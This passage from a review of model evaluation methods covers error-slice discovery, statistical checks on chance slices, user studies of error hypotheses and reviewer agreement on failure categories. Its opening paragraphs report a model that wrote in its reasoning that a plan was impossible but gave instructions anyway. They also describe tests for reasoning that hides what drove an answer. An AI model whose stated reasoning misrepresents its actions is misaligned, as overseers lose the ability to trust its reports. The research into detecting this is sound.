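There are therefore two things to check, and the first is whether the reasoning is true. Sarch and colleagues note that a model can write a coherent chain of steps that the picture doesn't support. Their format makes this easier to detect because each step includes a location that an evaluator can inspect. After reinforcement learning, the claims of the model trained with gaze as a guide matched their locations more reliably than those of the model trained without gaze.

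The other question is whether the reasoning affected the answer, which can't be established just by checking that its statements are true. Wu and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes noted in its reasoning that a plan was impossible but gave instructions anyway. These cases show that what the model wrote didn't match what it did, but they don't show how often reasoning that agrees with the answer played no part in producing it.

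To test whether a written reasoning step influenced a model's answer, an evaluator can change or delete the step and let the model continue. If the answer stays the same despite these changes, the step probably had little influence, although other reasons may have been enough to produce the same answer. To find reasons missing from the text, the evaluator can add a misleading hint to the question. If the answer switches to the hinted option and the reasoning never mentions the hint, the text has left out a reason for the answer.

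## Searching for groups of related errors

The patterns in *Shared Interest* sort items by where the model's evidence lies, so twenty "distractor" errors may show twenty unrelated things. A developer who wants to collect better training data needs to know what the pictures the model gets wrong have in common, for example that they show bicycles at night. An error slice is a group of items that share a recognisable property and on which the model does worse than average. Slice discovery searches automatically for error slices that nobody specified in advance.

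### High error and a shared property

In *Domino*, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) require that the model be less accurate on a slice than on the other items by some minimum amount, and that the slice be coherent, meaning that its items share a concept people can understand.

A group of items can easily have a high error rate or a shared property without having both. The set of all the model's errors has an error rate of 100%, but its members may have nothing in common. The model may handle pictures taken at night well, even though they share an obvious property. Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, encountered the second problem when they clustered similar census records and credit card transactions. They compared the model's average loss, a penalty that grows as the model gives the correct answer a lower probability, inside and outside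 each cluster. The average difference was around zero and sometimes negative, so grouping similar items did not reveal where the model performed poorly.

The Slice Finder method works on tables with named columns. It selects groups of rows, called slices, using conditions such as "education = doctorate", and adds further conditions only where the simpler slice isn't already a problem. In one census example, a model that predicted income had an average loss of 0.56 for people with doctorates and 0.35 overall. Because conditions define each slice, a reader can see what its rows have in common. Photographs and texts have no such columns, so searching them requires another way to tell which items are alike.

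### How Domino works

Some models that detect collapsed lungs in X-rays have learned to rely on chest drains, which doctors use to treat the condition. These models often make mistakes on patients without a drain. If the dataset doesn't record who had a drain, the search has to find this group from the X-rays.

Domino, the method of Eyuboglu and colleagues, first converts each input into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. For photographs it uses CLIP, which was trained to give a picture and its caption similar embeddings. Pictures with similar content therefore have embeddings close to each other and to those of phrases that describe them.

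The second step fits a mixture model, which assumes that every item comes from one of several hidden groups. Each group has a typical region of the embedding space, a typical mix of correct labels and a typical mix of predictions. How well an item fits a group depends on the product

P(group) × P(embedding | group) × P(label | group)^γ × P(prediction | group)^γ

The setting γ controls how much the labels and predictions count. Suppose that 90% of the pictures in each of two groups, A and B, show collapsed lungs, and that the model calls 90% of the pictures in A healthy and 10% of those in B. For a collapsed lung that the model called healthy, the labels and predictions favour A by 9 to 1 when γ is 1, and by 81 to 1 when γ is 2. If the groups are equally common and the picture looks 20 times more typical of B, it goes to B when γ is 1 and to A when γ is 2. With γ at 0, Domino would group pictures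 only by appearance, and with a very high γ it would group them almost entirely by label and prediction.

In the third step, Domino averages the embeddings in a group and subtracts the average for the group's most common class. Without the subtraction, the best description of a group of birds photographed with no sky would probably be "bird". Domino then compares the result with a list of thousands of candidate phrases and returns the closest one, so it can only name a property on the list.

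### Recovering slices that researchers planted

Nobody has a complete list of a real model's error slices, so Eyuboglu and colleagues created 1,235 test cases with known ones, using photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. In some cases, the slice was a rare subclass that made up 1% to 10% of its class. In others, the class usually appeared with something else, as birds do with sky, or one subclass had many wrong labels. When they used trained models, they kept only cases where accuracy on the slice was at least ten percentage points lower than outside it. Other cases used simulated predictions, because a trained model may also have error slices that the researchers didn't create, and a method that found one of these would be wrongly marked as failing.

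Domino's results were the best in 2022, but it recovered the planted slice in only 36% of cases. No earlier method exceeded 23%. Domino ranked the slice's exact name first in 35% of cases.

CLIP's benefit was also less general than the overall result suggests. On photographs with simulated predictions, CLIP's embeddings beat those of BiT, a model trained on images alone, by nine percentage points, but there was no difference with trained models. When the slice came from a correlation, grouping photographs by their label and prediction worked better than Domino. If a model has learned to associate birds with sky, for example, most of the birds it misses may already be ones without sky, so the embeddings would add little.

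The scores measure precision-at-10, the share of a group's ten highest-ranked items that belong to the planted slice. This shows whether an analyst would see good examples, but not whether the rest of the group fits or how much of the slice is missing.

### Other definitions of coherence

A model can get two similar-looking pictures wrong for different reasons. In *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023) therefore call a group of test items, or slice, coherent if its items are "wrong for the same reason". They attribute the errors to the training data, so their method, InfEmbed, groups test items that the same training examples influence in the same way. A training example's influence on a test item is an estimate of how much the item's loss would change if developers removed that example and retrained the model.

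When only the model's last layer counts, the similarity of two items is the product of two terms. One measures how similar the model's internal representations of the items are. The other compares their errors, where an item's error is the correct answer minus the model's probabilities. If a model gives a cat a 10% probability of being a cat and 90% of being a dog, its error is (1, 0) − (0.1, 0.9) = (0.9, −0.9). Multiplying matching entries and adding them up gives the following values for this cat and another item:

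| Other item | Its error | Similarity of the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Another cat, mistaken for a dog with 90% confidence | (0.9, −0.9) | 1.62 |
| A cat, recognised with 95% confidence | (0.05, −0.05) | 0.09 |
| A dog, mistaken for a cat with 90% confidence | (−0.9, 0.9) | −1.62 |

InfEmbed therefore separates errors from successes, and one kind of confusion from another, without a setting like γ. It can also list the training examples that most hurt the model's performance on a slice. In one ImageNet slice, a network had misclassified both vine snakes and analogue clocks. The most harmful training pictures all contained a clock hand, which looks somewhat like a thin snake. An analyst grouping pictures by subject would be unlikely to put the two together. However, InfEmbed needs the model's gradients and training data, while Domino needs only its predictions.

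Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, define coherence by closeness instead. They link each item to its nearest neighbours among CLIP embeddings. A slice's manifold compactness is the average number of an item's neighbours that are also in the slice. Since larger slices can contain more neighbours, comparisons must use slices of the same size. Their method, MCSD, chooses a slice that maximises

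total loss + λ × number of neighbour links inside the slice

up to a size that the analyst sets in advance. With λ at 0, it would pick the items with the highest loss, whatever they showed. With a very large λ, it would pick the most tightly linked group, even if the model made no errors there. Because MCSD uses losses instead of class predictions, it also works for object detection. It found pictures taken at night on which a detector was worse at finding pedestrians.

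Both teams used photographs from Domino's benchmark and reported precision-at-10:

| Method | Tested by | Rare subclass | Correlation | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | Wang and colleagues | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| InfEmbed | Wang and colleagues | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Domino | Yu and colleagues | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| MCSD | Yu and colleagues | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.61 |

Each new method beats Domino in its own paper. But Domino's scores differ by 8 to 13 points between the two papers, so the table can't show whether InfEmbed is better than MCSD. MCSD had the highest manifold compactness, but this is weak evidence of quality because MCSD is designed to maximise compactness.

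On SpotCheck, a benchmark of artificial pictures, InfEmbed found 91% of the planted faults and PlaneSpot, the best earlier method, found 85%. InfEmbed's false discovery rate was 0.15, about twice PlaneSpot's 0.07. Wang and colleagues call this an improvement, but whether it is one depends on how much effort an analyst needs to check a false slice.

*CB-SLICE* (2026) defines a shared cause differently, for models that first predict named concepts and then use them to choose a label. It groups errors in which the model got the same concepts wrong. The analyst immediately sees which concepts the model mispredicted, but most models do not predict concepts first.

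### Slices that appear by chance

Suppose a model errs on 5% of items and its errors follow no pattern. A random group of 50 items will contain 2.5 errors on average, but about 3.8% of such groups will contain six or more, an error rate of at least 12%. A search through 1,000 random groups would therefore find about 38 with error rates this high by chance. Choosing groups whose items share an obvious property doesn't prevent this, because the same calculation applies when the property is unrelated to the errors.

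A stricter threshold removes these false slices but also removes many real ones. An analyst could require at least 11 errors in 50 items to keep the chance of any false slice among the 1,000 groups below 5%. A real slice with an error rate of 20%, four times the average, would fall below that threshold 58% of the time.

Chung and colleagues use a more flexible rule called alpha-investing. The search starts with a budget of tolerated false positives, uses some of it on each test, and regains some whenever it finds a significant slice. The rule limits the expected number of false slices relative to the expected number of slices reported, and the analyst doesn't need to know the number of tests in advance. Slice Finder tests large slices with large differences first, because they are the most likely to be real.

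By contrast, *FreaAI* (2021) tests whether a slice contains fewer correct answers than a random group of the same size would, and reports the slice if the p-value is below 0.05. That threshold is reasonable for a single slice, but with 1,000 candidates, dozens would pass by chance.

A better safeguard is to search one set of items, write down the candidate slices, and then test them on items that played no part in the search. If 50 new items from a single candidate slice are tested, six errors are convincing. The real slice, with its 20% error rate, would produce at least that many 95% of the time, while only one or two of the 38 false slices would. Fresh data also help when the search drew a group's boundaries around known errors, which inflates the group's error rate in the original data.

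New items must be added to the slice based on their content, whether or not the model got them wrong. InfEmbed uses an item's label and the model's prediction to assign it to a group, so a group can have a very high error rate almost entirely because of how it was formed. On a news dataset, a classifier made 475 errors, and nine of InfEmbed's 25 groups contained roughly 440 of them. One group consisted of 45 business stories, all of which the classifier labelled "world". Wang and colleagues suggest that country names misled the classifier. The group's 0% accuracy does not support that explanation, because the group contains no business stories that the classifier got right. A proper test would measure the error rate on all new business stories that name a country.

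*MCSD* reports a slice of chest X-rays from ill patients on which the model's accuracy was 31.5%, compared with 45.5% for ill patients overall. The sampled images from this slice were all frontal views, but the view may have nothing to do with the errors if the model does just as badly on side views.

According to *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024), a model that does badly on a discovered slice often does not do badly on all the items that fit the slice's description, a problem that *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) examined with users. The 2024 paper therefore treats discovered slices as hypotheses, and its tool, SemSlicer, is meant to collect every item that fits a description. *GH-ESD* (2025) adds a test of whether errors become more common as items fit the description more closely. If darkness causes the errors, for example, the model should fail more often as pictures get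 darker. One version of the test keeps a hypothesis only if the rank correlation between fit and error is at least 0.5 and statistically significant.

### Searching where people are right

A slice can pass all of these tests even when the model is not at fault. If a dataset consistently gives one kind of item the wrong label, a model that answers correctly will have a high error rate on that group, and the rate will also be high on fresh data with the same flaw. In the news dataset, InfEmbed found a group of 139 stories, mostly labeled "science and technology", that the classifier mostly called "business". The stories were about technology companies and their products, so the labels may have been wrong.

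Searching only the items that people get right and the model gets wrong excludes most errors caused by wrong labels or unreadable items. Suppose a model makes 100 errors on a task with 16 categories. Forty of the items have wrong labels, 20 are unreadable, and 40 show real faults of the model. A person who recognises the mislabelled objects will be marked wrong on all of them, and guessing will produce about one right answer on the unreadable items. If the person is right on 90% of the remaining 40, the search will cover about 37 items, of which 36 are real faults. This raises the share of real faults from 40% to 97%, but the search misses the four faults on which the person was also wrong.

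Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, shows how common wrong labels are among model errors. Guo compared the answers of 66 image classifiers with a careful relabelling of ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures:

| Pictures | Share with a wrong label |
|---|---|
| All | 11.1% |
| Those that one ResNet-50 got wrong | 28% |
| Those that all 66 classifiers got wrong | 61% |

The items that every model misses have the most suspect labels, so they are less useful for finding serious faults than they may seem. Only 11% of them were correctly labelled pictures of a single object where no classifier named anything in the picture.

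A human check seems to reduce the share of wrong labels among pictures selected because a model got them wrong. ImageNet-A contains pictures that a classifier got wrong and that people then selected as clear pictures of single objects. Guo's annotator found wrong labels in 10% of a sample, about the same share as in ImageNet as a whole. When Guo selected ImageNet pictures by model errors in a similar way, but without the human check, 24% of the selected pictures had wrong labels. The human check may not explain the whole difference, because the two sets contain different pictures and the annotator could not decide on 60 of the 200 in the sample.

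Models still make many errors after bad labels are removed. Guo selected pictures that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers got wrong and tested 36 other models on them. These models' accuracy was 22% on all the selected pictures and 44% on 444 of them whose labels two relabellings had confirmed.

Human answers are an imperfect filter for model errors. If people often confuse two species of snake, the person who wrote the label and the person taking the test may make the same mistake, and a model that names the right species will look wrong. The filter also removes errors that people share with the model, so a developer who wants to find those needs experts or verified labels.

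Few studies search for slices this way. Domino, InfEmbed and MCSD use the dataset's labels without checking whether people agree with them. The tangram study from the first section compared human and model accuracy, but used the words in the messages as its groups. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, came closer with IntegrAI, which searches for regions of the embedding space where a person should follow or ignore an AI's advice. Items that the person and the AI both get right or both get wrong do not affect the gain that the search maximises, because following the advice makes no difference. Regions where people should ignore the AI are therefore mostly useful for finding errors that only the AI makes.

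The researchers compared IntegrAI with other ways of finding regions by calculating how often a person who followed each method's recommendations would be wrong:

| Task | IntegrAI | Domino | K-means clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic lights in blurred pictures | 17.8% | 18.9% | 19.0% |
| Exam questions | 45.3% | 48.1% | 45.3% |
| Sentiment of a text | 20.2% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| People in photographs | 22.6% | 22.7% | 23.2% |

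The gains are small, and on exam questions ordinary clustering did equally well. IntegrAI was also poor at recovering regions planted by the researchers, scoring between 0.02 and 0.17 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. These results do not show that searching for disagreement is a bad idea, because the methods also differ in how they define a region, and the goal was to advise people rather than diagnose the model. A direct test would run the same method on all model errors and then only on those that people avoid, and count how many slices from each run replicate on new data.

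### Grouping the failures of language models

Bad questions are just as big a problem for language models. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, cleaned 15 older benchmarks by inspecting every question that at least one of several models got wrong. On most of these benchmarks, more than half of the models' failures came from wrong answer keys or badly written questions. They removed 352 of 600 questions about pictures.

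The remaining failures showed a clear pattern. When a question asked which of two events happened second, several models named the first more than 85% of the time. The models date from January 2025, so newer ones may not share this fault. But an error slice should provide results like this, because a developer can test them by writing new questions of the same type.

Wrong answer keys can form patterns too. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found three recurring sources. The most common was the way a benchmark was built. For example, RM-Bench, a set of paired responses, sometimes matches a very short response labeled "better" with a detailed one that contains a deliberate flaw. The short response may leave out so much that the flawed one is still more useful. The other two sources were errors copied from older benchmarks and questions without a single best answer.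 An automatic search could easily report the short responses as an error slice, since they share an obvious property and models often disagree with the key.

Other recent methods search for failures by generating new questions. *ProbeLLM* (2026) automates this search and clusters the failures it finds. Models with higher error rates had more clusters (r = 0.864), which the paper interprets as more diverse failures. But a model that makes more errors will tend to fill more clusters even if it fails in the same ways as a model that makes fewer. If two models both have 20 equally common kinds of failure, 10 errors will cover about 8 kinds on average, and 50 errors will cover about 18. Comparing the same number of errors from each model would remove this effect. *ProbeLLM* also uses tools to generate the reference answers, so someone needs to check those answers before treating a cluster as a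 weakness of the model.

A language model can also describe what the examples in a group have in common. Mozannar and colleagues gave a model 15 examples from inside a region and five from outside it, and the model wrote a description. Their method then looked for outside examples that fitted the description well and inside examples that fitted it badly, and asked for a new version. For pictures that all contained an apple, the model wrote "fruit" when it saw only examples from inside the region, and "apple" when it also saw examples from outside.

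Yu and colleagues used MCSD to find a slice of toxic comments on which a classifier's accuracy was 25%, compared with 61% for toxic comments overall. They asked ChatGPT to compare ten comments from the slice with ten from all toxic comments. It described the slice as critical of conservatism and supportive of marginalised groups, and the researchers agreed after checking the comments. They conclude that the classifier tends to overlook toxicity in comments that are very positive about minorities. However, MCSD favours comments that resemble one another, so any slice it finds is likely to share a topic. To show that this topic causes errors, the researchers would need to test the classifier on other toxic comments about it.

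*Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025) also uses toxicity classification, but involves people in the search. The algorithm picks an item, a person says whether it belongs to the suspected slice, and the algorithm uses the answer to decide which items to ask about next. This requires far fewer human judgements than labelling the whole dataset, but the person must already be able to recognise the slice.

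## How people find and check error patterns

A slice discovery method returns a group of items on which a model often fails, but a developer can't act on it until someone works out what the items share. That person inspects the group, states a hypothesis, collects every item that fits it, and tests whether the model does worse on those items.

The later steps matter because the items in a slice can be misleading. Suppose a model finds the giraffe in 85% of giraffe photos. The test set includes 200 photos of giraffes next to zebras, and the model finds the giraffe in 170 of them. A method that favours errors could return 20 of these photos, including 16 of the 30 failures. Anyone who saw zebras in every photo and an 80% error rate would probably conclude that zebras confuse the model. But the error rate for all 200 photos is 15%, the same as for giraffe photos overall, so a developer who collected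 more zebra photos would waste the effort.

### How often people's hypotheses are right

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues measured this in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, a 2023 user study. They trained a model to detect objects in everyday photographs and chose five objects: airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. Two slice discovery methods, Domino and PlaneSpot, each supplied four slices per object. As a baseline, the researchers drew four sets per object at random from the photos the model got wrong.

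Fifteen computer science students with some training in machine learning each saw 12 of the 60 sets, without knowing which method had produced them. For each set, they looked at 20 photos with the model's errors marked, wrote a hypothesis, and selected the photos that fitted it. Three people saw each set, which gave 180 hypotheses.

The researchers then searched for up to 40 photos that fitted each hypothesis. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy on these photos was more than 20 percentage points below its accuracy on a comparison sample of the same object. They left out 44 hypotheses for which they found fewer than 15 photos.

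| Source of the photos | Correct hypotheses | Photos that fitted the hypothesis (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |

Both algorithms' slices had significantly more fitting photos than the random errors did, but only Domino's led to significantly more correct hypotheses. The standard errors of about 7 to 8 points were calculated as if the hypotheses were independent, but each person wrote 12 of them, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. Domino's 38-point lead is still good evidence that its slices helped, although more than a quarter of the hypotheses based on them were wrong.

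How well a hypothesis fitted the photos had almost no relation to whether it was correct (the rank correlation was 0.06). Hypotheses from the two algorithms were correct 61% of the time overall and 60% of the time when they fitted at least 15 of the 20 photos. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the algorithms, which are designed to return many errors, may pick an unrepresentative part of a group, as in the zebra example.

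People also interpreted the same photos differently. All three people wrote equivalent hypotheses for only 25% of the algorithms' slices, including one where they agreed that the model struggled with broccoli on pizza. For 30% of the slices, all three hypotheses differed. When people disagree, a team could test each of their hypotheses.

Other evaluations of slice discovery tools often omit this test. In *HiBug2* (2025), four practitioners compared a new tool with its predecessor, and all four preferred the new one on every criterion, including how coherent and useful its slices were. The study did not check whether the slices led them to correct hypotheses, and Johnson and colleagues' results suggest that coherence is a poor indicator of this.

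### Collecting the items that fit

Reviewing every photo for 180 hypotheses would have taken too long, so Johnson and colleagues used CLIP to rank the photos by how well they matched each description, then inspected the top 80. CLIP tends to rank clear, unobstructed views first, which are often easier for the model being tested. For example, that model found the broccoli in 88% of the 100 photos closest to "a photo of broccoli", but in only 58% of all broccoli photos.

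Whether a hypothesis counts as correct can therefore depend on the comparison. For example, an accuracy of 60% on the photos that fit a hypothesis about broccoli would be 28 points below the accuracy on the CLIP sample but slightly above the average for all broccoli photos. The researchers used the CLIP sample because they had found the fitting photos with a similar search. This is reasonable if both searches are equally biased towards easy photos. In a small test of five hypotheses, however, accuracy on the fitting photos was 47% with the original search and 30% with a different one. The study's main findings held under all the methods the researchers tried, so the comparison between Domino and the baseline is more reliable than the exact percentage of correct hypotheses.

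An analyst can also bias the test by choosing the group's boundary after seeing the errors. *VISLIX* (2025) presents a tool for exploring groups of errors. In one example, an expert searched for "Car in the snow weather" and adjusted a slider to include five false detections and eight missed cars. The reported precision (0.38) and recall (0.27) imply that the detector found three of the group's 11 labelled cars. With so few cars, the 95% interval for the share it finds runs from 6% to 61%, and this doesn't account for the bias from how the boundary was chosen. The expert concluded that snow, branches and low visibility can affect the model. This is plausible, but confirming it would require a test on a group defined in advance.

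A language model can collect the text examples needed to check a suspected error pattern. *What Is Wrong with My Model?*, by Yang, Hong and colleagues, introduces SemSlicer, which uses a language model to answer a yes-or-no question about every item in a dataset. Suppose a developer suspects that a toxicity classifier makes more mistakes on comments about Muslims. Searching for "muslim" or "islam" would miss relevant comments that use neither word, so SemSlicer uses the language model to judge whether each comment is related to Muslims. A stronger model can help write the question and label a few examples, and a smaller, cheaper model then labels the whole dataset.

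The researchers tested it on 26 groups whose members were already known. They measured performance with the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of selected items that belong to the group) and recall (the share of the group that was selected). The best automatic version averaged 71.6%, and the best version with a person editing the question averaged 75.9%. Scores varied widely between groups. The version with a person editing scored 96.5% on artificial comments about trans people but 10.9% on real comments about men.

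Some of the low scores came from faulty human labels. The researchers reread 40 comments that SemSlicer had apparently selected by mistake and judged that 24 of them did belong. For example, the original annotators had missed comments about Christianity that mentioned scripture or a church.

Selecting one group from 6,000 comments cost an estimated $0.26 to $1.70 automatically, or up to $9.56 with human editing, compared with $432 for crowdworkers. At the lower prices, a developer can afford to test many hypotheses, but testing more of them makes it more important to correct for chance findings.

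The effect of selection errors depends on which items are wrongly included or left out. Suppose a classifier is right on 60% of a group and 90% of everything else. If only half of the selected items belong to the group, and all are typical, measured accuracy will be 75%, so the weakness will look half as large as it is. But if the selection misses items that the classifier handles well, the classifier can appear to have a weakness that it doesn't have. Both kinds of error occurred in the tests. Accuracy was significantly below average on seven of the 26 true groups, and SemSlicer identified all seven. It also wrongly flagged comments about gay people, because accuracy was 63.8% on the comments it selected but 70.6% on the true group. A developer should therefore check some of the rejected items as well as the selected ones.

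Looking at the selected items can also help people improve their hypothesis. In a case study, the only participant, a researcher, wanted to know how a model's agreement with human judgements varied across texts related to gender. Many of the selected texts only contained gendered pronouns, and the researcher realised they were actually interested in power imbalances. They created three new groups in seven minutes, then noticed that the model agreed much less with people over 40 on texts about age-related power imbalance. This pattern may be real, but it needs testing on new texts because the researcher found it after revising the criterion on the same data.

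### Recognising a known pattern in new items

An error pattern, even a correct one, is of little use to people who can't tell which items it covers. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) proposes two measures for deciding which patterns are worth teaching. Coverage is the share of all the model's errors that fall in the group of items the pattern describes, and the error ratio is the number of errors in that group divided by the number of correct answers in it. If a model makes 50 errors and a group contains 10 of them along with 20 correct answers, coverage is 20% and the error ratio is 0.5.

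They considered a group worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5, meaning the model got at least one item in three wrong. A group can meet this threshold even if the model does no worse on it than elsewhere. For GPT-3.5-turbo, every subject among the maths questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, met the threshold, so the patterns together covered all of the model's errors there. This is a useful warning about maths, but it does not identify which maths questions the model is more likely to get wrong. On a set of school maths problems, only one group met the threshold for GPT-4o, and it covered 11.2% of that model's errors.

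In a user study, 20 people looked at 20 exam questions and decided whether they would use the model for each. They then read descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses and judged the same questions again. Eighteen of them became better at anticipating the model's errors. No control group saw the questions twice without the descriptions, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the questions a second time.

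The results for individual subjects suggest that the descriptions did affect people's judgements. The share of correct judgements rose from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios. Stringham and colleagues found that nearly all the subjects where judgements improved appeared by name in the descriptions, whereas people seemed to have applied other descriptions to questions that did not clearly match them. Testing a pattern should therefore include checking whether different people apply it to the same items.

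### The *Shared Interest* case studies

Boggust and colleagues developed a method that sorts items by how a saliency map overlaps with a human annotation, and they explored it in three case studies. In the first, they spent 30 minutes with a dermatologist examining a model that classified skin lesions as cancerous or benign. The annotations outlined the lesions, and LIME produced the saliency maps. The researchers showed examples of each pattern, and the dermatologist chose what to explore further.

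The dermatologist began to trust the model after seeing it answer correctly based on the lesion. Using nearby skin was not obviously wrong, because cancerous cells can extend beyond the lesion's visible edge. But in many other images, the model relied on skin away from the lesion or on artefacts that appeared only in the dataset's benign images. A model that treats such an artefact as a sign of a benign lesion could miss a cancer when the artefact is present. The dermatologist could accept a few of these cases, but said "I would discard the model" after seeing how many there were.

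The session produced a good hypothesis but did not test it. A test would add the artefacts to images of cancerous lesions, or cover the artefacts in benign images, and check whether the model's answers changed. Some of the apparent reliance on skin may come from the saliency rule, which kept LIME's five most supportive regions. If a small lesion filled only one of those regions, the other four would have to lie outside it. The rule is a weaker explanation for the apparent reliance on artefacts, because LIME had to select them from everything else in the image.

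In the second case study, one of the developers of SIS, another saliency method, spent 45 minutes with beer reviews they had analysed before. In the original analysis, they had skimmed a large unsorted file. This time the reviews were sorted by pattern, and they quickly noticed that the model sometimes predicted a good rating for appearance from the word "beautiful" alone. They also noticed the faulty annotations mentioned earlier for the first time. Sorting probably helped, but the developer's familiarity with the data and the interviewers' questions may have helped too.

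The third case study was a demonstration without an outside participant. A user marks part of an image, and the tool returns the categories whose saliency maps best match the marked region. For a photo of an otterhound, the tool returned three other dog breeds when the whole dog was marked, and also returned dog breeds when only the snout was marked. It returned "sombrero", "cowboy hat" and "bonnet" for a person's hat, and "cleaver", "notebook" and "space bar" for a hand.

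The results for the hand suggest that the model may associate these objects with the hands that often hold or touch them. To test this, the user would need pictures of cleavers with and without hands. The tool always returns the best-matching categories, even when the match is poor. A category can also match the region well even if the model gives it a very low probability.

Two participants are enough to show that users can find faulty annotations with the tool, since anyone can read those annotations and confirm that they are faulty. The sessions can't show how often users would find real problems, or whether they would find more than by browsing unsorted examples. Even if only 22% of users benefited from the tool, there would be a 5% chance that two users picked at random both did. These two were not picked at random, and one had developed a related method. The dermatologist's decision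 shows that the tool can change someone's trust in a model, but we can't tell whether that decision was right without testing the model on new patients.

### Agreement on error categories

Reviewers often read a language model's individual failures and sort them into categories. If two reviewers put the same failure in different categories, the category counts are unreliable. Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026), in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, sorted 1,196 failures from GitHub and 397 from research papers into 65 types. The failures came from systems in which a language model plans a task and carries it out with tools. In a pilot, kappa, a measure of agreement between reviewers, was only about 0.3 to 0.4, largely because some cases were borderline and reviewers interpreted the categories inconsistently. The researchers therefore rewrote the definitions before the main round.

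*AlphaDiana* (2026) also examined errors in the recorded steps of such systems, using 17 categories. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) used fixed rules instead of a language model to label how models failed to use the evidence they were given. The table compares how closely people agreed with each other and with the automatic labels.

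| Failures | Two people | Automatic labels and people |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, GitHub | Kappa 0.65 | Kappa 0.81 |
| Li and colleagues, research papers | Kappa 0.72 | Kappa 0.72 |
| *AlphaDiana* | 86.8% (kappa 0.47) | 88.0% (kappa 0.54) |
| *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization* | 71.0% | 51.3% (kappa 0.36) |

The GitHub row does not show that a language model is a more reliable reviewer than a person, because the two figures come from different samples and the first person's labels may not have been fully independent of the model's. Language model suggestions were among the tools used to propose candidate labels, whereas the second person labelled 150 GitHub failures without seeing any earlier labels. Li and colleagues therefore report the two kinds of agreement separately and treat agreement with the language model as auxiliary evidence.

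In *AlphaDiana*, 86.8% agreement corresponds to a kappa of only 0.47 because chance agreement was about 75%. If each decision was whether a particular error was present, two reviewers who each said yes about 15% of the time would agree that often by chance. Most of their agreement would be that an error was absent.

The rules in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization* matched the final human label on only 154 of 300 failures. The paper therefore uses them for overall totals but not to label individual failures. Those totals are accurate only if the rules wrongly add about as many failures to each category as they wrongly remove.

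Reviewers must also decide whether each failure is a genuine model error or the result of a faulty or ambiguous question. For *On the Limits of Scale* (2026), three people made this judgment on a sample of 127 questions, with fairly good agreement (a kappa of 0.65 across all three). Claude Opus 4.6 matched their majority vote on 84.3% of the questions, but labeling every failure a genuine error would have given the same score. GPT-5.4 matched it on 88.2%, only five more questions.

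The same paper reports that people blamed the question in 15.7% of cases, compared with 2.6% for GPT-5.4 and 10.5% for Claude, and concludes that people are quicker to find fault with a question. Neither model's percentage matches a whole number of the 127 questions, so the model figures probably come from a different set. The human sample also deliberately included extra questions that a model had flagged, which would raise the human figure, so the comparison is weak evidence that people and models apply different standards.

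Discussion usually improves agreement between reviewers. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), two reviewers first agreed on 71.4% of 21 cases from one dataset. After discussing the definitions, they agreed on 88.2% of labels in one classification and 83.3% in another. The discussion may have made the definitions clearer, but the reviewers may also have picked up shared habits that the definitions don't include. A third reviewer who has only the written definitions can help distinguish these two effects.

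Language models now also help create the categories. In *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026), a model proposed a category for each error and a person approved, rejected or changed it. On a sample of 50 errors, human and model reviewers later agreed with a kappa of at least 0.57. Having a model propose categories saves work, but a person who sees a plausible suggestion may accept it without considering alternatives. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) avoided this by having people describe what went wrong in 200 failed runs before they saw the categories.

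Other researchers leave most of the coding to models. For *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025), five language models proposed and merged categories. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) has four language models label five runs at a time, with a target kappa of at least 0.75. If agreement falls short, it edits the categories and tries again, for up to five rounds. Repeated attempts on such small samples make it easier to reach the target by luck. The models also discuss their labels, so their final agreement is not independent. Since language models often share errors, they could also agree on a category that people would reject.

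Even perfect agreement on a category doesn't show that it explains the failures. If agents repeat themselves in 40% of failed runs but also in 38% of successful ones, the 40% is weak evidence that repetition causes failure. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* therefore includes a comparison set of 500 successful runs, which a model labels without being told the outcome.
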